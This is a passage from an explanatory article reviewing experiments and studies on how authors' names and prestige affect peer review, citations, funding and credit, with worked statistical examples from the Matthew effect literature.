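The evidence for that reading is weak. Reviewers in both groups found fewer than one of the five errors on average, so a famous name could not have lowered that number by much. Okike suggested that reviewers might have been concentrating on larger issues. An experiment with errors that about half of reviewers catch would be much more informative.

Reviewers may find more or fewer errors in a manuscript because of features unrelated to those errors. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a note from the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, one of them the journal Okike used, assessed a fabricated clinical trial. The two versions differed only in whether the trial had found a difference between treatments. Reviewers detected more errors in the version that found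 no difference and gave its methods lower scores. A prestigious name might therefore affect scrutiny too, although Okike and colleagues did not detect such an effect.

Okike's design also had no group that saw obscure authors. The gap in recommendations might therefore have arisen because reviewers are harsher towards anonymous papers, whoever wrote them. Huber and colleagues raise this objection, but reviewers in their own experiment were harsher when they saw Inoua's name than when they saw no name. General harshness towards anonymous papers would produce the opposite result, so it is probably not the full explanation.

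### One paper and two very different names

All of Huber and colleagues' reports are about one finance paper, so adding thousands of reviewers would only have made the estimate for that paper more precise. The paper was also unusually likely to show a large gap in rejections. Reviewers who saw it with no name split almost evenly on whether to reject it, so even a modest change of opinion could alter many recommendations. Suppose reviewers' opinions of a paper follow a bell curve, and a name moves the whole curve up or down. The rejection rates then imply that replacing Inoua's name with Smith's raised opinions by about 1.15 standard deviations. If the two names moved opinions equally far for a stronger paper that 10 percent of reviewers would reject unsigned, 20 percent would reject it under Inoua's name and 2 percent under Smith's, a gap of 18 points instead of 43.

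Few journals ever have to choose between a Nobel laureate and an author with 42 citations, and smaller differences in status may matter much less. When Nielsen and colleagues asked 4,147 scientists to rate abstracts credited to higher- or lower-status universities, they found almost no difference. On a scale from 4 to 20, the 99 percent confidence intervals for the average differences ran from −0.26 to 0.28 points. But a university is a weaker signal than a famous person's name, and the scientists were answering a survey in which their ratings had no consequences. The two studies are compatible, and together they give no reason to expect a 43-point gap between, say, a professor at a leading university and one at an average university.

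Huber and colleagues note that Smith is light-skinned and Inoua dark-skinned, so part of the gap may be due to racial discrimination rather than fame. A second pair of authors with a different combination of fame and background would help separate the two effects.

Reviewers knew they were taking part in a study, because European data protection law and university ethics rules required their consent. About 81 percent of those who accepted the invitation agreed to continue. The consent page did not reveal that the experiment was about names, and the researchers found no significant differences between those who consented and those who refused. Everyone saw the same notice, so it cannot by itself explain why the recommendations differed between names, but it could have affected how much they differed. Reviewers who guessed the purpose would probably have tried to look impartial, which would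 have narrowed the gap.

Okike's reviewers had less warning, because the journal told them that a study would take place in the coming year and let them opt out, but did not say which manuscript was the test. The researchers did not register the study in advance, in case reviewers came across the entry. The prominent names still had an effect in the same direction as Smith's name, so the effect does not seem to depend on reviewers knowing that a particular paper is part of an experiment.

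### A halo or a reasonable inference

Huber and colleagues think the most plausible explanation for their result is a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing about a person spreads to things the rater knows less about. The reviewers knew Smith had done important work and may have assumed this paper was important too. In *Peer Review*, their summary of the resubmission study, Ceci and Peters (1982) also presented the study as a test for a halo effect.

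Two other explanations seem less likely. Friendship can't explain much, since few of the 534 reviewers would have known Smith personally. The reviewers also couldn't have hoped to win his favor, because the authors never learned who wrote the reports. Neither point shows that a halo was responsible, and Huber and colleagues say their data cannot identify the mechanism.

The ratings of figures and tables fit a halo effect fairly well. Reviewers can see for themselves whether a figure is appropriate, so an author's reputation should add little, yet the ratings still varied with the author's name. But reviewers may have skimmed the figures and guessed, or based all six answers on their opinion of the whole paper.

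A reviewer might also have treated Smith's record as evidence of quality. In a *Financial Times* column that Equality by Lot (2022) reposted, the science writer Anjana Ahuja mentions the argument that prizes are one benchmark of quality and therefore a reasonable shortcut. Whether prizes justify a shift of 1.15 standard deviations depends on how much better prizewinners' papers are and how badly reviewers misjudge papers. If all the disagreement between reviewers is reading error, and its variance equals the prior variance, the shift is justified when the average paper by an author like Smith is better than about 87 percent of papers by authors like Inoua. If the reading-error variance is four times as large, the average paper only has to be better than about 72 percent of them. The experiment didn't measure the difference in quality or the reading error. Okike's reviewers missed most of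 the planted errors, which suggests that reading error can be large.

Huber and colleagues discuss a study in which David Card and Stefano DellaVigna compared reviewers' recommendations at four economics journals with the citations that the papers later received. Card and DellaVigna concluded that reviewers and editors held prolific authors to a higher standard than others. This conclusion assumes that citations are a fair measure of quality, but readers may cite a paper partly because its author is famous. Card and DellaVigna surveyed economists about that possibility and judged that it did not explain their result.

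## Hiding authors' names from peer reviewers

Unlike Huber and colleagues, a journal studying its ordinary submissions can't show the same paper under two different names. It can only show or hide the real authors. Because prestigious authors may also write better papers, researchers measure how much their advantage shrinks when the journal hides the names:

(prestigious − other, names shown) − (prestigious − other, names hidden)

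Suppose a journal accepts 40 percent of papers by well-known authors and 20 percent of papers by unknown ones when reviewers see the names. When the names are hidden, it accepts 34 percent and 23 percent. The well-known authors' advantage falls from 20 percentage points to 11, so seeing the names accounts for 9 points. The remaining 11 could come from better papers, or from reviewers who worked out who the authors were.

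Researchers would have to check how the papers fared later to find out how much of the 9 points is justified. Of the researchers cited below, only Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021) tried this, in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*

### Randomized trials in economics and computer science

From 1987 to 1989, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers submitted to the *American Economic Review* to single- or double-anonymized review. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) summarizes her results, published in 1991. Acceptance rates differed little between the two systems for authors at the top and bottom institutions. Authors at middle-ranking institutions, foreign authors and authors outside academia did better when reviewers saw their names.

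These results don't fit a simple preference for prestige. Reviewers may have recognized many papers from top departments, in which case hiding the names would have changed little for those papers. But that wouldn't explain why foreign authors did better with their names showing.

Tomkins and colleagues ran a trial at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split 242 reviewers into two equal groups and showed the authors' names to only one group. Each of the 500 papers was assigned to two reviewers from each group, although 47 papers received only three reviews. The researchers tested whether reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by prestigious authors than the ratings from reviewers who didn't see them would predict.

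| Prestige of at least one author | Papers | Odds multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at a top company | 90 | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 |
| Famous | 81 | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 |
| Works at a top university | 135 | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |

"Famous" here meant having at least 100 publications and three earlier papers at the conference. The top companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! and Facebook.

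Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds multiplier of 2.10 doesn't mean recommendations more than doubled. In the fitted model, an average-quality paper with none of the features the researchers tracked had about a 14 percent chance of a positive review from a reviewer who saw the authors' names. A famous author would raise that chance to about 21 percent, and an author at a top company to about 25 percent.

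Average scores, rankings and review lengths were nearly the same whether or not reviewers saw the authors' names, so comparing averages would have missed the effect.

The trial ended before reviewers discussed the papers, because Tomkins and colleagues did not want a paper's chance of acceptance to depend on its experimental condition. All reviewers could see the authors' names from then on. The trial therefore measured the effect on individual recommendations, but not on final decisions or the quality of accepted papers.

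### An objection to the WSDM analysis

Stelmakh and colleagues object to the WSDM analysis because its quality scores were noisy. When two reviewers scored the same paper without seeing the authors' names, the correlation between their scores was only 0.38.

A simplified calculation shows how much apparent bias that noise could create. Let V be the variance in true quality among papers and E the variance of one reviewer's error. If the correlation between reviewers is V / (V + E) = 0.38, then E is about 1.63V. Averaging two reviewers halves the error variance. If famous authors' papers really are better, a linear regression that controls for the average rating will wrongly attribute this share of the difference to the names:

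(E/2) / (E/2 + V) ≈ 0.45

If famous authors' papers are one point better, the analysis will show a bias of about 0.45 points even when reviewers ignore names.

Stelmakh and colleagues simulated reviewers who had no bias and agreed with each other more than the real reviewers did. The test should have falsely detected bias 5 percent of the time, but when prestige and quality were correlated, it could do so half the time or more. A larger conference would make the problem worse, because the test would measure the same spurious difference more precisely.

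How much noise matters depends on how much better the prestigious authors' papers were. Tomkins and colleagues estimated that a famous name had the same effect as a 0.61 standard deviation increase in a paper's quality rating. By a rough calculation, noise could explain that whole effect only if famous authors' papers were about one standard deviation better in true quality, which would put their average paper above 84 percent of the others. If the difference were half a standard deviation, noise would explain about half of the effect. The estimates for famous authors and top universities would then no longer be statistically significant, and the estimate for top companies would be barely significant.

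Stelmakh and colleagues also criticize how the conference matched reviewers to papers. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and one group saw the authors' names while bidding. That group bid for fewer papers, an average of 19.9 compared with 24.9 for the other group, and favored papers from top universities and companies. If lenient reviewers seek out famous authors, those authors will get kinder reviews when names are visible, even if the names don't affect how any reviewer judges a paper. Tomkins and colleagues had acknowledged that bidding could affect their results.

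Stelmakh and colleagues propose a test that pairs a reviewer who saw the names with one who didn't, and keeps only the papers on which the two disagreed. It doesn't need a measure of quality. Suppose that in these disagreements, the reviewer who saw the names was the favorable one for 60 percent of the famous authors' papers and 45 percent of the others. Both reviewers in a pair read the same paper, so a difference in quality between the two sets of papers can't by itself produce the 15-point gap. To keep the groups comparable, reviewers would bid without seeing names, and the conference would assign two reviewers to each paper before randomly choosing which one sees the names. Stelmakh and colleagues say they are not trying to show that the WSDM reviewers were unbiased.

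### A trial at an ecology journal

Charles Fox and colleagues randomized 1,432 manuscripts at *Functional Ecology* and published the results in 2023. Hilda Bastian examines their paper and data in a PLOS blog post, *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review*. (Blank's trial, which isn't on Bastian's list, was slightly larger.) Fox's trial used authors' countries as a stand-in for prestige, counting highly developed and English-speaking countries as more prestigious. Bastian concludes that hiding names appeared to reduce the advantage of authors from these countries after the first round of review, though she is unsure by how much.

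Part of her uncertainty is about what counted as success. After the first round, editors could invite a revision, reject the manuscript but allow a new version, or reject it outright. The main analyses combined the first two outcomes, although they are very different for an author. One of the prestige results was statistically significant for the combined outcome but not for invitations to revise alone. Fox and colleagues did not follow the manuscripts to publication, so the trial did not measure their later quality.

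Bastian also found no published plan for the analysis, and the trial ran for three years instead of the intended two. All three authors were editors at the journal. Readers can't rule out that the researchers chose the analysis or the stopping date after seeing the data, though none of this means the result is wrong.

Editors can bring back an advantage that hiding authors' names from reviewers removes. At *Functional Ecology*, editors were more likely to send a manuscript to reviewers if its authors came from a highly developed or English-speaking country.

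According to Bastian, the three largest earlier trials, all at medical journals, found either no effect of hiding names or a small one among reviewers who had not guessed the authors. These trials don't necessarily contradict the newer results. Some tested whether hiding names improved the quality of reviews, which could stay the same even if prestigious authors' ratings fell relative to others'. *The present and future of peer review* cites a study of medical conference abstracts in which reviewers favored authors from prestigious institutions in the United States and other English-speaking countries when names were visible.

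### Before and after at ICLR

The machine learning conference ICLR began hiding authors' names in 2018. Sun and colleagues studied 5,027 of its submissions from 2017 to 2020 and measured prestige by the authors' average citations. Whether reviewers could see the names depended on the year, not on random assignment, so other changes between years could have affected the results.

In 2017, papers by the most-cited authors scored about 0.92 points higher on a ten-point scale than papers by the least-cited. After reviewers could no longer see authors' names, the gap was about 0.82 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is −0.36 to 0.55 points, so the gap could have halved or grown. The gap in acceptance rates fell from 32 percentage points to 29, but that change is also too uncertain to show that hiding names had an effect.

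Sun and colleagues suspected that a straight-line model might miss an effect concentrated among top authors, so they also divided each year's papers into thirds by author prestige. Scores for the most prestigious third fell significantly from 2017 to 2018, while scores for the other two thirds did not. They conclude that hiding names reduced an advantage for top authors, but a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in another don't show that the two falls differed. In the straight-line model, scores fell by about 0.30 points for the most-cited authors and 0.20 for the least-cited. Much of the decline may therefore have been unrelated to prestige. Acceptance rates did not change significantly.

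Sun and colleagues' evidence on quality comes from rejected papers. Papers rejected in 2018, when names were hidden, received fewer citations within two years than those rejected in 2017. This could mean that reviewers had become better at spotting weak papers. Sun and colleagues note that reviewers might instead have become harsher towards novel work, which often takes longer to attract citations.

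Authors also tended to put papers online later in 2018, when 55 percent first appeared after the conference's decision, up from 12 percent in 2017. A paper that first appears after a rejection may attract less attention than an equally good paper that people have already read. The change in timing also prevented Sun and colleagues from reliably comparing accepted papers.

Prestige still predicted acceptance when the names were hidden. In 2019, the acceptance rate fell by about three percentage points for every ten-percentile drop in prestige. In 2020, after the conference replaced its ten-point scale with four possible scores, it fell by only 1.8 points. Sun and colleagues think the coarser scale reduced bias, for instance by removing a way to express slight preferences for reputable authors. But the coarser scale may also have captured less of the difference in quality that reviewers noticed,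 which would shrink the gap too if prestigious authors' papers were better.

### When reviewers disagree more

Reviewers of the same ICLR paper disagreed with each other more after the conference began hiding authors' names. The increase was statistically significant for papers in the top and middle thirds by prestige, but not for those in the bottom third. Disagreement did not rise again from 2018 to 2019, so a steady trend is a less likely explanation.

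More disagreement could mean worse reviewing. In the earlier example, a rational reviewer with a reading-error variance of 1 gave her own reading half the weight when she saw the names. Without them, her expectations are vaguer, so she gives her reading about 56 percent of the weight. Reviewers of the same paper disagree because of their reading errors, so hiding the names increases the typical disagreement by about 11 percent. It also makes her estimates slightly less accurate.

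If names bias reviewers, hiding them could increase both disagreement and accuracy. Reviewers who scored papers entirely by the author's fame would agree perfectly without assessing the papers' quality. Bias towards a name is also harder to correct by adding reviewers. Averaging three reviewers' scores will cancel some of their unrelated mistakes, but if all three overrate a paper by half a point because they admire its author, the average will still be half a point too high.

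The ICLR result suggests that seeing authors' names had made reviewers' opinions more similar, but it doesn't show whether the shared opinion was more accurate. The citations that rejected papers received are weak evidence that it was less accurate.

### Letting authors decide

Removing every clue to an author's identity takes work, and authors often miss some. IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, has introduced double-anonymized review at all the journals it owns. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors’ identities*, report that the publisher encouraged authors to hide their names but did not require it. The publisher had estimated that full enforcement would take editors another 1,878 hours a year.

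Smirnova and colleagues analyzed 156,015 submissions to 57 journals from January 2018 to February 2022. Forty-nine of the journals adopted the policy at different times between November 2020 and December 2021. This let the researchers compare journals that had switched with journals that had not yet switched, although they did not randomize the order. The table shows the estimated effect of the policy, in percentage points, on papers that editors sent out for review.

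| First author's previous citations | Positive first-round review | Final acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.4 | +5.6 |
| 1 to 100 | −1.8 | −4.6 |
| More than 100 | −1.0 (not significant) | −2.2 (not significant) |

The gap in acceptance rates between the most-cited and uncited authors narrowed by about eight percentage points. The effects on acceptance were larger than those on reviews, apparently because editors gave the most weight to the most negative review. Smirnova and colleagues did not measure the later quality of the papers.

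The policy did not significantly affect editors' initial decisions on whether to send papers to reviewers. Editors always saw the names, so a change at that stage would have suggested that something other than hiding names was affecting the results. Reviewers received invitations without authors' names both before and after the policy took effect, so it did not alter what they knew about the author when they agreed to review.

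Only 22 percent of submissions under the policy were anonymous, so the effect of anonymity itself must be larger than the effects in the table. If the policy worked only by hiding names, anonymity raised the acceptance rate by about 19 percentage points for uncited authors who chose it. But reviewers may also have favored authors for following the publisher's advice, which Smirnova and colleagues could not rule out.

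The middle group lost the most, which is similar to Blank's finding that authors at middle-ranking institutions benefited most from visible names. The policy may have had less effect on the most-cited authors because they were less likely to hide their names, though 19 percent of them did.

Voluntary anonymity could eventually stop concealing authors' prestige. If the most famous authors always show their names, reviewers will expect less of an anonymous author, which gives the next most famous authors a reason to show theirs. If this continues, only the least-known authors will remain anonymous, and reviewers will be able to infer roughly how prominent an author is from the missing name. Smirnova and colleagues found little sign that authors were behaving so strategically. Authors in the United States and Germany hid their names more often than those in China and India, who arguably had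 more to gain.

When *Nature*'s publisher let authors at 25 journals choose to hide their names from reviewers, 12 percent did. The share was 4 percent at the most prestigious institutions and 13 percent at the least prestigious. The journals accepted 25 percent of anonymous papers and 44 percent of the rest, but the two groups of authors already differed, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of anonymity.

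Smirnova and colleagues also describe a case in which authors didn't choose whether their names were hidden. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, sometimes shortened the list of authors on a proposal to "et al." A proposal's chance of publication fell significantly more when this hid a high-status author than when it hid a low-status one. Timothy Simcoe and David Waguespack, who studied these proposals, concluded that visible status explained up to three-quarters of the difference in publication rates between authors.

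### When reviewers guess the author

Reviewers can sometimes identify authors even when their names are hidden. At *Functional Ecology*, 53 percent of reviewers who did not see the names guessed whose work they were reading. In an earlier trial at the medical journal *BMJ*, 42 percent identified the authors.

Reviewers in computer science seem to identify authors less often. Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, asked reviewers at ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference, whether they knew who had written each paper. In the 451 reviews he analyzed most closely, 24 percent said they knew, 19 percent had a reasonable guess and 56 percent had no idea. He also describes a study of three other conferences in which reviewers offered a guess in only 14 to 30 percent of reviews, though most of those guesses named at least one author correctly. Some of the other reviewers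 may have had a guess without reporting it.

Preprints, papers posted online before publication, make it easier for reviewers to identify authors. At the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, authors had posted just over half of the submissions online, and 21 percent of those had been seen by at least one reviewer. Shah cites another study in which more than a third of reviewers at two leading conferences searched for their assigned papers. In a small field, reviewers may not need to search. Fox has pointed out that ecologists often become known for studying a particular species or place, which can identify them as clearly as their names would.

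Unmasking usually makes the effect of names look smaller than it is, because some reviewers in the hidden group have the same information as those in the other group. If a fraction u of reviewers in the hidden group know the author, and respond as they would to a visible name, then

measured effect = (1 − u) × effect of fully hiding the name

With u at 0.53, a trial would detect slightly less than half of the full effect. Its result would still be a fair estimate of what the journal's policy achieves, because reviewers would also guess authors' identities under that policy.

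Researchers can't always recover the full effect by dividing the measured effect by 1 − u, where u is the share of authors whom reviewers identify, because reviewers may recognize famous authors more often than unknown ones. Suppose they identify 60 percent of famous authors and 10 percent of unknown ones. Hiding names then removes only 40 percent of the bonus for fame but 90 percent of the penalty for obscurity. A reviewer who wrongly attributes an unknown author's paper to someone famous may also give it the bonus for fame.

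Leaving out the reviewers who guessed correctly would also bias the comparison. Shah cites a study of seven biomedical journals in which more experienced researchers were more likely to identify a paper's authors when the names were hidden. Removing correct guessers from the group that didn't see the names, but no one from the group that did, would leave the two groups with different levels of experience. This difference could partly explain the small effect in the earlier medical trials among reviewers who did not guess correctly.

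At ITCS, reviewers submitted their reviews before learning the authors' names and could then revise them. They changed the overall score in only 32 of the 451 reviews, and the changes had almost no correlation with the rank of the authors' institutions (0.019, p = 0.72). Reviewers who already knew who the authors were changed about 5 percent of their scores, compared with about 7 percent for those who had no idea, so most changes probably had causes other than learning the names.

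Reviewers may have been reluctant to change an opinion they had already written down, especially since they knew Shah would analyze any changes. The names may have slightly affected their confidence. Reviewers who changed their self-reported expertise tended to raise it when the institution's rank fitted their initial verdict, as when they had liked a paper from a highly ranked university. The correlation was statistically significant but weak, and only 17 reviews changed in this way.

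## The Matthew effect and how credit accumulates

A peer-review trial measures how an author's name affects one decision about one paper. The sociologist Robert Merton asked how such decisions add up over a career. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), he wrote that highly regarded scientists receive "greater increments of recognition for particular scientific contributions", while colleagues withhold such recognition from those who have not yet made their mark. He named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have get more and those who have not lose even what they had.

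Merton relied mostly on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates said that famous scientists got more credit than unknown ones, both when the two wrote a paper together and when they made the same discovery independently. One physicist recalled being irritated, before he was known, when famous people got credit for things he had also worked out. By the time of the interview, he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton found this testimony persuasive because the laureates had benefited from the pattern they described. But interviews can't show how common the pattern was, or whether the contributions were comparable.

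### Credit, attention and resources

Merton defined the Matthew effect as readers giving more credit to the better-known of two scientists who do equally good work. He also proposed that more people notice a paper when its author is famous. One laureate described a dilemma about whether to sign a student's paper. If he left his name off, perhaps nobody would read it, but if he added it, the student wouldn't get enough credit.

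Merton had some evidence that attention was scarce. About half the research reports in leading psychology journals had been read or skimmed by 1 percent of psychologists or fewer within a couple of months of publication. Psychologists based 15 to 23 percent of their reading choices on who the authors were. Merton thought that choosing papers this way could help science, since eminent scientists had often done important work before. But he worried that it also led people to neglect important papers by unknown authors, as they had neglected Gregor Mendel's work on heredity.

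At the end of his paper, Merton argues that successful research centers get more money and attract better students, so their later work may really be better. He calls this cumulative advantage. Six American universities had trained 22 percent of the country's PhDs in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 percent of those who later won Nobel Prizes. These figures don't show how much the universities contributed, because those universities may have admitted the most talented students.

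Most attribution experiments measure only credit. Every participant receives the text, so a famous name can't attract extra readers, and the text is the same under both names, so better resources can't improve it. Huber and colleagues also measured some of the effect on attention, finding that more people agreed to review the paper when it carried Smith's name.

### Citations to papers written before an appointment

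Merton observed that many writers as good as the members of the French Academy never got in, because it has only 40 seats. Prizes and appointments can likewise create a large difference in status between people whose work is about equally good. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) used one such appointment to test whether higher status brings extra credit. They followed 424 life scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American research funder, between 1984 and 2003.

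An HHMI appointment brings a large budget, which could improve a scientist's later papers, so Azoulay and colleagues counted new citations to papers the scientists had published before the appointment. They tried to pair each paper with one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not an HHMI appointment. The paired papers had to come from the same journal and year and have nearly the same number of citations up to the time of the appointment. They found a match for 3,636 of the 7,469 papers.

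After the appointment, the average difference in citations was small. Papers published two or more years earlier showed little or no increase. Papers from the year just before the appointment gained about 24 extra citations over the next ten years, compared with an average of 68 for the matched papers. That gain would move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. Among these recent papers, the increase was larger for those in less prestigious journals, on newer topics, or by less eminent scientists. A rational reader would also rely more on the author's standing when a paper's quality is harder to judge.

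The result for recent papers is also the one most open to doubt. A paper published a year before the appointment has had little time to collect citations, so matching on past citations controls less well for its quality. The selection panel may have chosen a scientist because it recognized that her latest paper was important, in which case the paper would have gained citations without the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues found that members of the National Academy of Sciences and existing HHMI investigators, who make up the panels, did not account for the increase. Panelists were therefore probably not just citing papers they had discovered in the applications, but they may still have spotted good work early.

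Citation counts can't be used to distinguish credit from attention either. More people may have cited the papers because the appointment raised their opinion of the work, or because it led them to read the papers.

The researchers also found that papers written after the appointment received about ten more citations, or 12 percent more, than papers by scientists with similar records. When they also matched the papers by journal, the difference shrank by more than a third. Matching authors only by their records can therefore make differences between papers look like an effect of status.

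### Proposals with missing names

The Internet Engineering Task Force's use of "et al." comes closer to isolating the effect of authors' names on attention. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) explains that the organization announced each new proposal by email. Between 2000 and 2003, busy clerical staff sometimes replaced authors' names in these emails with "et al.", especially just before meetings. The proposal's front page still listed every name, so the missing names mattered most to people deciding whether to open it.

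The researchers counted authors as high-status if they had ever chaired a working group, a role similar to editing a journal. The table shows the publication rates implied by the researchers' simplest analysis of 3,719 proposals that individuals submitted on their own initiative.

| | Names in the email | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No chair among the authors | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Chair among the authors | 15.5% | 3.9% |

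Hiding the names was associated with a drop of 11.6 percentage points for proposals by chairs and 5 points for other proposals. The 6.6-point difference is about two-thirds of the 10-point advantage that chairs had when their names were visible. *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), the published version of the study, puts this share at up to three-quarters.

Staff had hidden a chair's name on only 127 proposals, and 3.9 percent of these, about five, were published. About 13 would be expected if hiding the name had lowered the publication rate of chairs' proposals by only 5 percentage points. Proposals not written by a chair already had a low publication rate, so it could fall by only a few percentage points. It fell by about nine-tenths, while the rate for chairs' proposals fell by three-quarters. If the rush before meetings reduced every proposal's chances by the same proportion, chairs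 would lose more percentage points even if nobody cared about names.

Simcoe and Waguespack partly addressed this problem by controlling for meeting dates and using a second measure of status, the number of documents the authors had already published with the organization. Hiding authors with more publications still reduced a proposal's chances. When the analysis included both measures, hiding a chair had almost no separate effect. Readers may have been responding more to an author's publication record than to their position as chair.

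Proposals by chairs were discussed on fewer mailing lists when the email hid the chair's name, which supports the attention explanation. They also received fewer replies, but that difference was not statistically significant. Hiding names made no difference to proposals from the working groups themselves, which already received more attention. About 47 percent of those proposals were published.

To test whether chairs' high status gave them an unfair advantage, Simcoe and Waguespack compared citations to the published documents. If chairs had faced a lower standard, more of their weak proposals would have been published, and their documents should have been cited less on average. The organization's other documents cited chairs' documents more, but those citations could also reflect status. Citations from patents showed no clear difference, and the results for academic journals were inconclusive.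 Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively concluded that names had been useful evidence of quality.

### Just above and below a funding line

Grant applicants just above the funding cutoff have nearly the same scores as those just below it, so the two groups should be similar except that one got the money. Thijs Bol and colleagues compared these groups in a 2018 study and found that applicants just above the cutoff later accumulated more than twice as much funding as those just below it, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*.

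Some of that gap arose because unsuccessful applicants stopped competing, and some because winners had more resources to spend on new applications. A gap could therefore have appeared even if funders treated later applications from both groups equally. The result also applies only to applicants whose proposals fell near the funding line.

Merton argued that recognition brings more funding and that the funding leads to better work. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied 814 finalists for early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council, 408 of whom were successful. They weighted the two groups to make them similar in age, previous funding, citations and other recorded characteristics. Winners later brought in much more grant income as lead researchers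 (about 1.2 standard deviations), but their publications and citations were almost the same as those of unsuccessful applicants.

Women who won received more citations than women who didn't, while men showed no significant difference. The gap between women and men could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.08, calculated from the published standard errors). Weighting also can't remove unrecorded differences, such as the quality of the proposals. The researchers left out 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won a similar award elsewhere, which probably made the remaining unsuccessful applicants look worse at raising money.

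Stavropoulou and Viney cite an American study in which a grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over five years. A grant may still improve research in ways that publication and citation counts don't measure, or allow someone to stay in science.

### What "28% to 61% of the variation" means

Comments on a website receive votes within hours, so researchers can observe many more judgments than in peer review. *Identity effects in social media* (Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on a social news site similar to Reddit. For each viewer, the site randomly showed or hid the name of each comment's author. Taylor writes in an early account of the study, *New Working Paper*, that 5 percent of viewers could not see a given commenter's name. The experiment lasted 89 weeks and included more than 6,400 viewers and nearly 350,000 comments by 3,725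 people (MIT Sloan, 2022).

Taylor and colleagues report that identity cues accounted for 28 to 61 percent of the variation in voting linked to three traits of the commenters: their production, reputation and reciprocity. Production is how much the person had posted, reputation is based on past votes, and reciprocity is whether the commenter had previously voted for the viewer's own comments. The percentages don't refer to all variation in votes. They compare how strongly each of these traits predicted votes when names were hidden with how much that relationship changed when names were visible:

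share = size of the change / (size of the change + size of the relationship when names were hidden)

Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*, set out the formula and reran the analysis. The table gives the original coefficients and both sets of percentages.

| Trait and type of vote | Names hidden | Change when visible | Original share | Rerun share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
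| Reputation, upvotes | +0.424 | +0.163 | 28% | 26% |
| Reputation, downvotes | −0.129 | −0.199 | 61% | 60% |
| Production, upvotes | −0.207 | +0.127 | 38% | 37% |
| Production, downvotes | +0.060 | +0.064 | 52% | 53% |
| Reciprocity, upvotes | +3.055 | +2.495 | 45% | 45% |
| Reciprocity, downvotes | −0.934 | −1.183 | 56% | 56% |

When names are visible, the total relationship between reputation and upvotes is 0.424 + 0.163 = 0.587. Hiding names removes 28 percent of it. The other 72 percent remains, perhaps because people with good reputations write better comments.

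When names were hidden, people who posted a lot received fewer upvotes per comment, and showing their names removed about three-fifths of that disadvantage. The 38 percent figure is misleading because the formula ignores plus and minus signs, which makes it look as if showing names created 38 percent of the disadvantage.

MIT Sloan's press release goes further and says that identity cues explained over half of the variance in people's votes. That can't be right, because the full statistical models, which also account for differences between viewers and between commenters, explain only about 4 to 12 percent of it.

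Chand and colleagues report a range of 15 to 60 percent, but the 15 percent figure is for replies, which the original range excludes. For votes alone, their range is 26 to 60 percent. They used the original script and data, but their analysis included slightly more observations. An alternative statistical model gave similar percentages.

According to Taylor's early account, commenters' names changed both people's opinions and who chose to vote, so they affected credit and attention together. Votes also feed into reputation, so a well-known commenter's extra upvotes may bring more later. The experiment could not track this process for an anonymous commenter because almost everyone else on the site could still see each commenter's name.

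### The same songs with different histories

Researchers can observe accumulation directly by starting the same process several times. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported an experiment in which visitors to a website could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors could not see other people's choices. The researchers randomly divided the rest into groups, and each visitor could see how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every group.

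Downloads were more unequal when people could see the counts, and different songs became popular in different groups. Quality still mattered, as songs that people liked when they couldn't see the counts seldom did very badly, and songs they disliked seldom did very well. But a song of middling appeal could become a hit in one group and go almost unnoticed in another. Since every group had the same songs, a few early downloads must have helped cause these differences.

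The download counts may have changed what people listened to without changing how much they liked it. Lynn (2016) describes mixed results in marketing research on whether popularity makes people think a product is better. The experiment shows that small early differences can grow when later choices depend on earlier ones. It doesn't show how large the Matthew effect is in science, because download counts aren't authors' names.

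### How a small advantage compounds

Suppose 10,000 researchers from prestigious universities and 10,000 from other universities are equally good. Each must pass five selection stages, such as a fellowship, a job and a major grant. At every stage, the chance of success is 44 percent for the prestigious group and 40 percent for the other.

| Stages passed | Other universities | Prestigious universities | Prestigious share of those left |
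|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,400 | 52% |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,936 | 55% |
| 3 | 640 | 852 | 57% |
| 4 | 256 | 375 | 59% |
| 5 | 102 | 165 | 62% |

The prestigious group has a 10 percent relative advantage at each stage. After five stages, its members are about 1.6 times (1.1⁵) as likely to remain as members of the other group. No single committee's decision looks very unfair, but the people who remain are far from evenly split between the two groups.

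The advantage in this example comes from a fixed label, whereas in Merton's account success itself brings more success. Whether the advantage compounds depends on how long people remember each success. Suppose two equally good researchers apply for a first grant and only one gets it. Both then enter five more competitions, each with a base chance of winning of 30 percent. If every previous win adds 10 percentage points, the expected gap between them grows by 10 percent each round, from 1 grant to about 1.6. If only the most recent result counts, the first winner has a 10-point advantage in the next round, a 1-point advantage in the round after that, and almost none later, so the expected gap ends at about 1.1 grants. The brief and limited increase in citations that Azoulay and colleagues found could fit this second pattern, although those scientists also gained large budgets that might have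 had longer effects.

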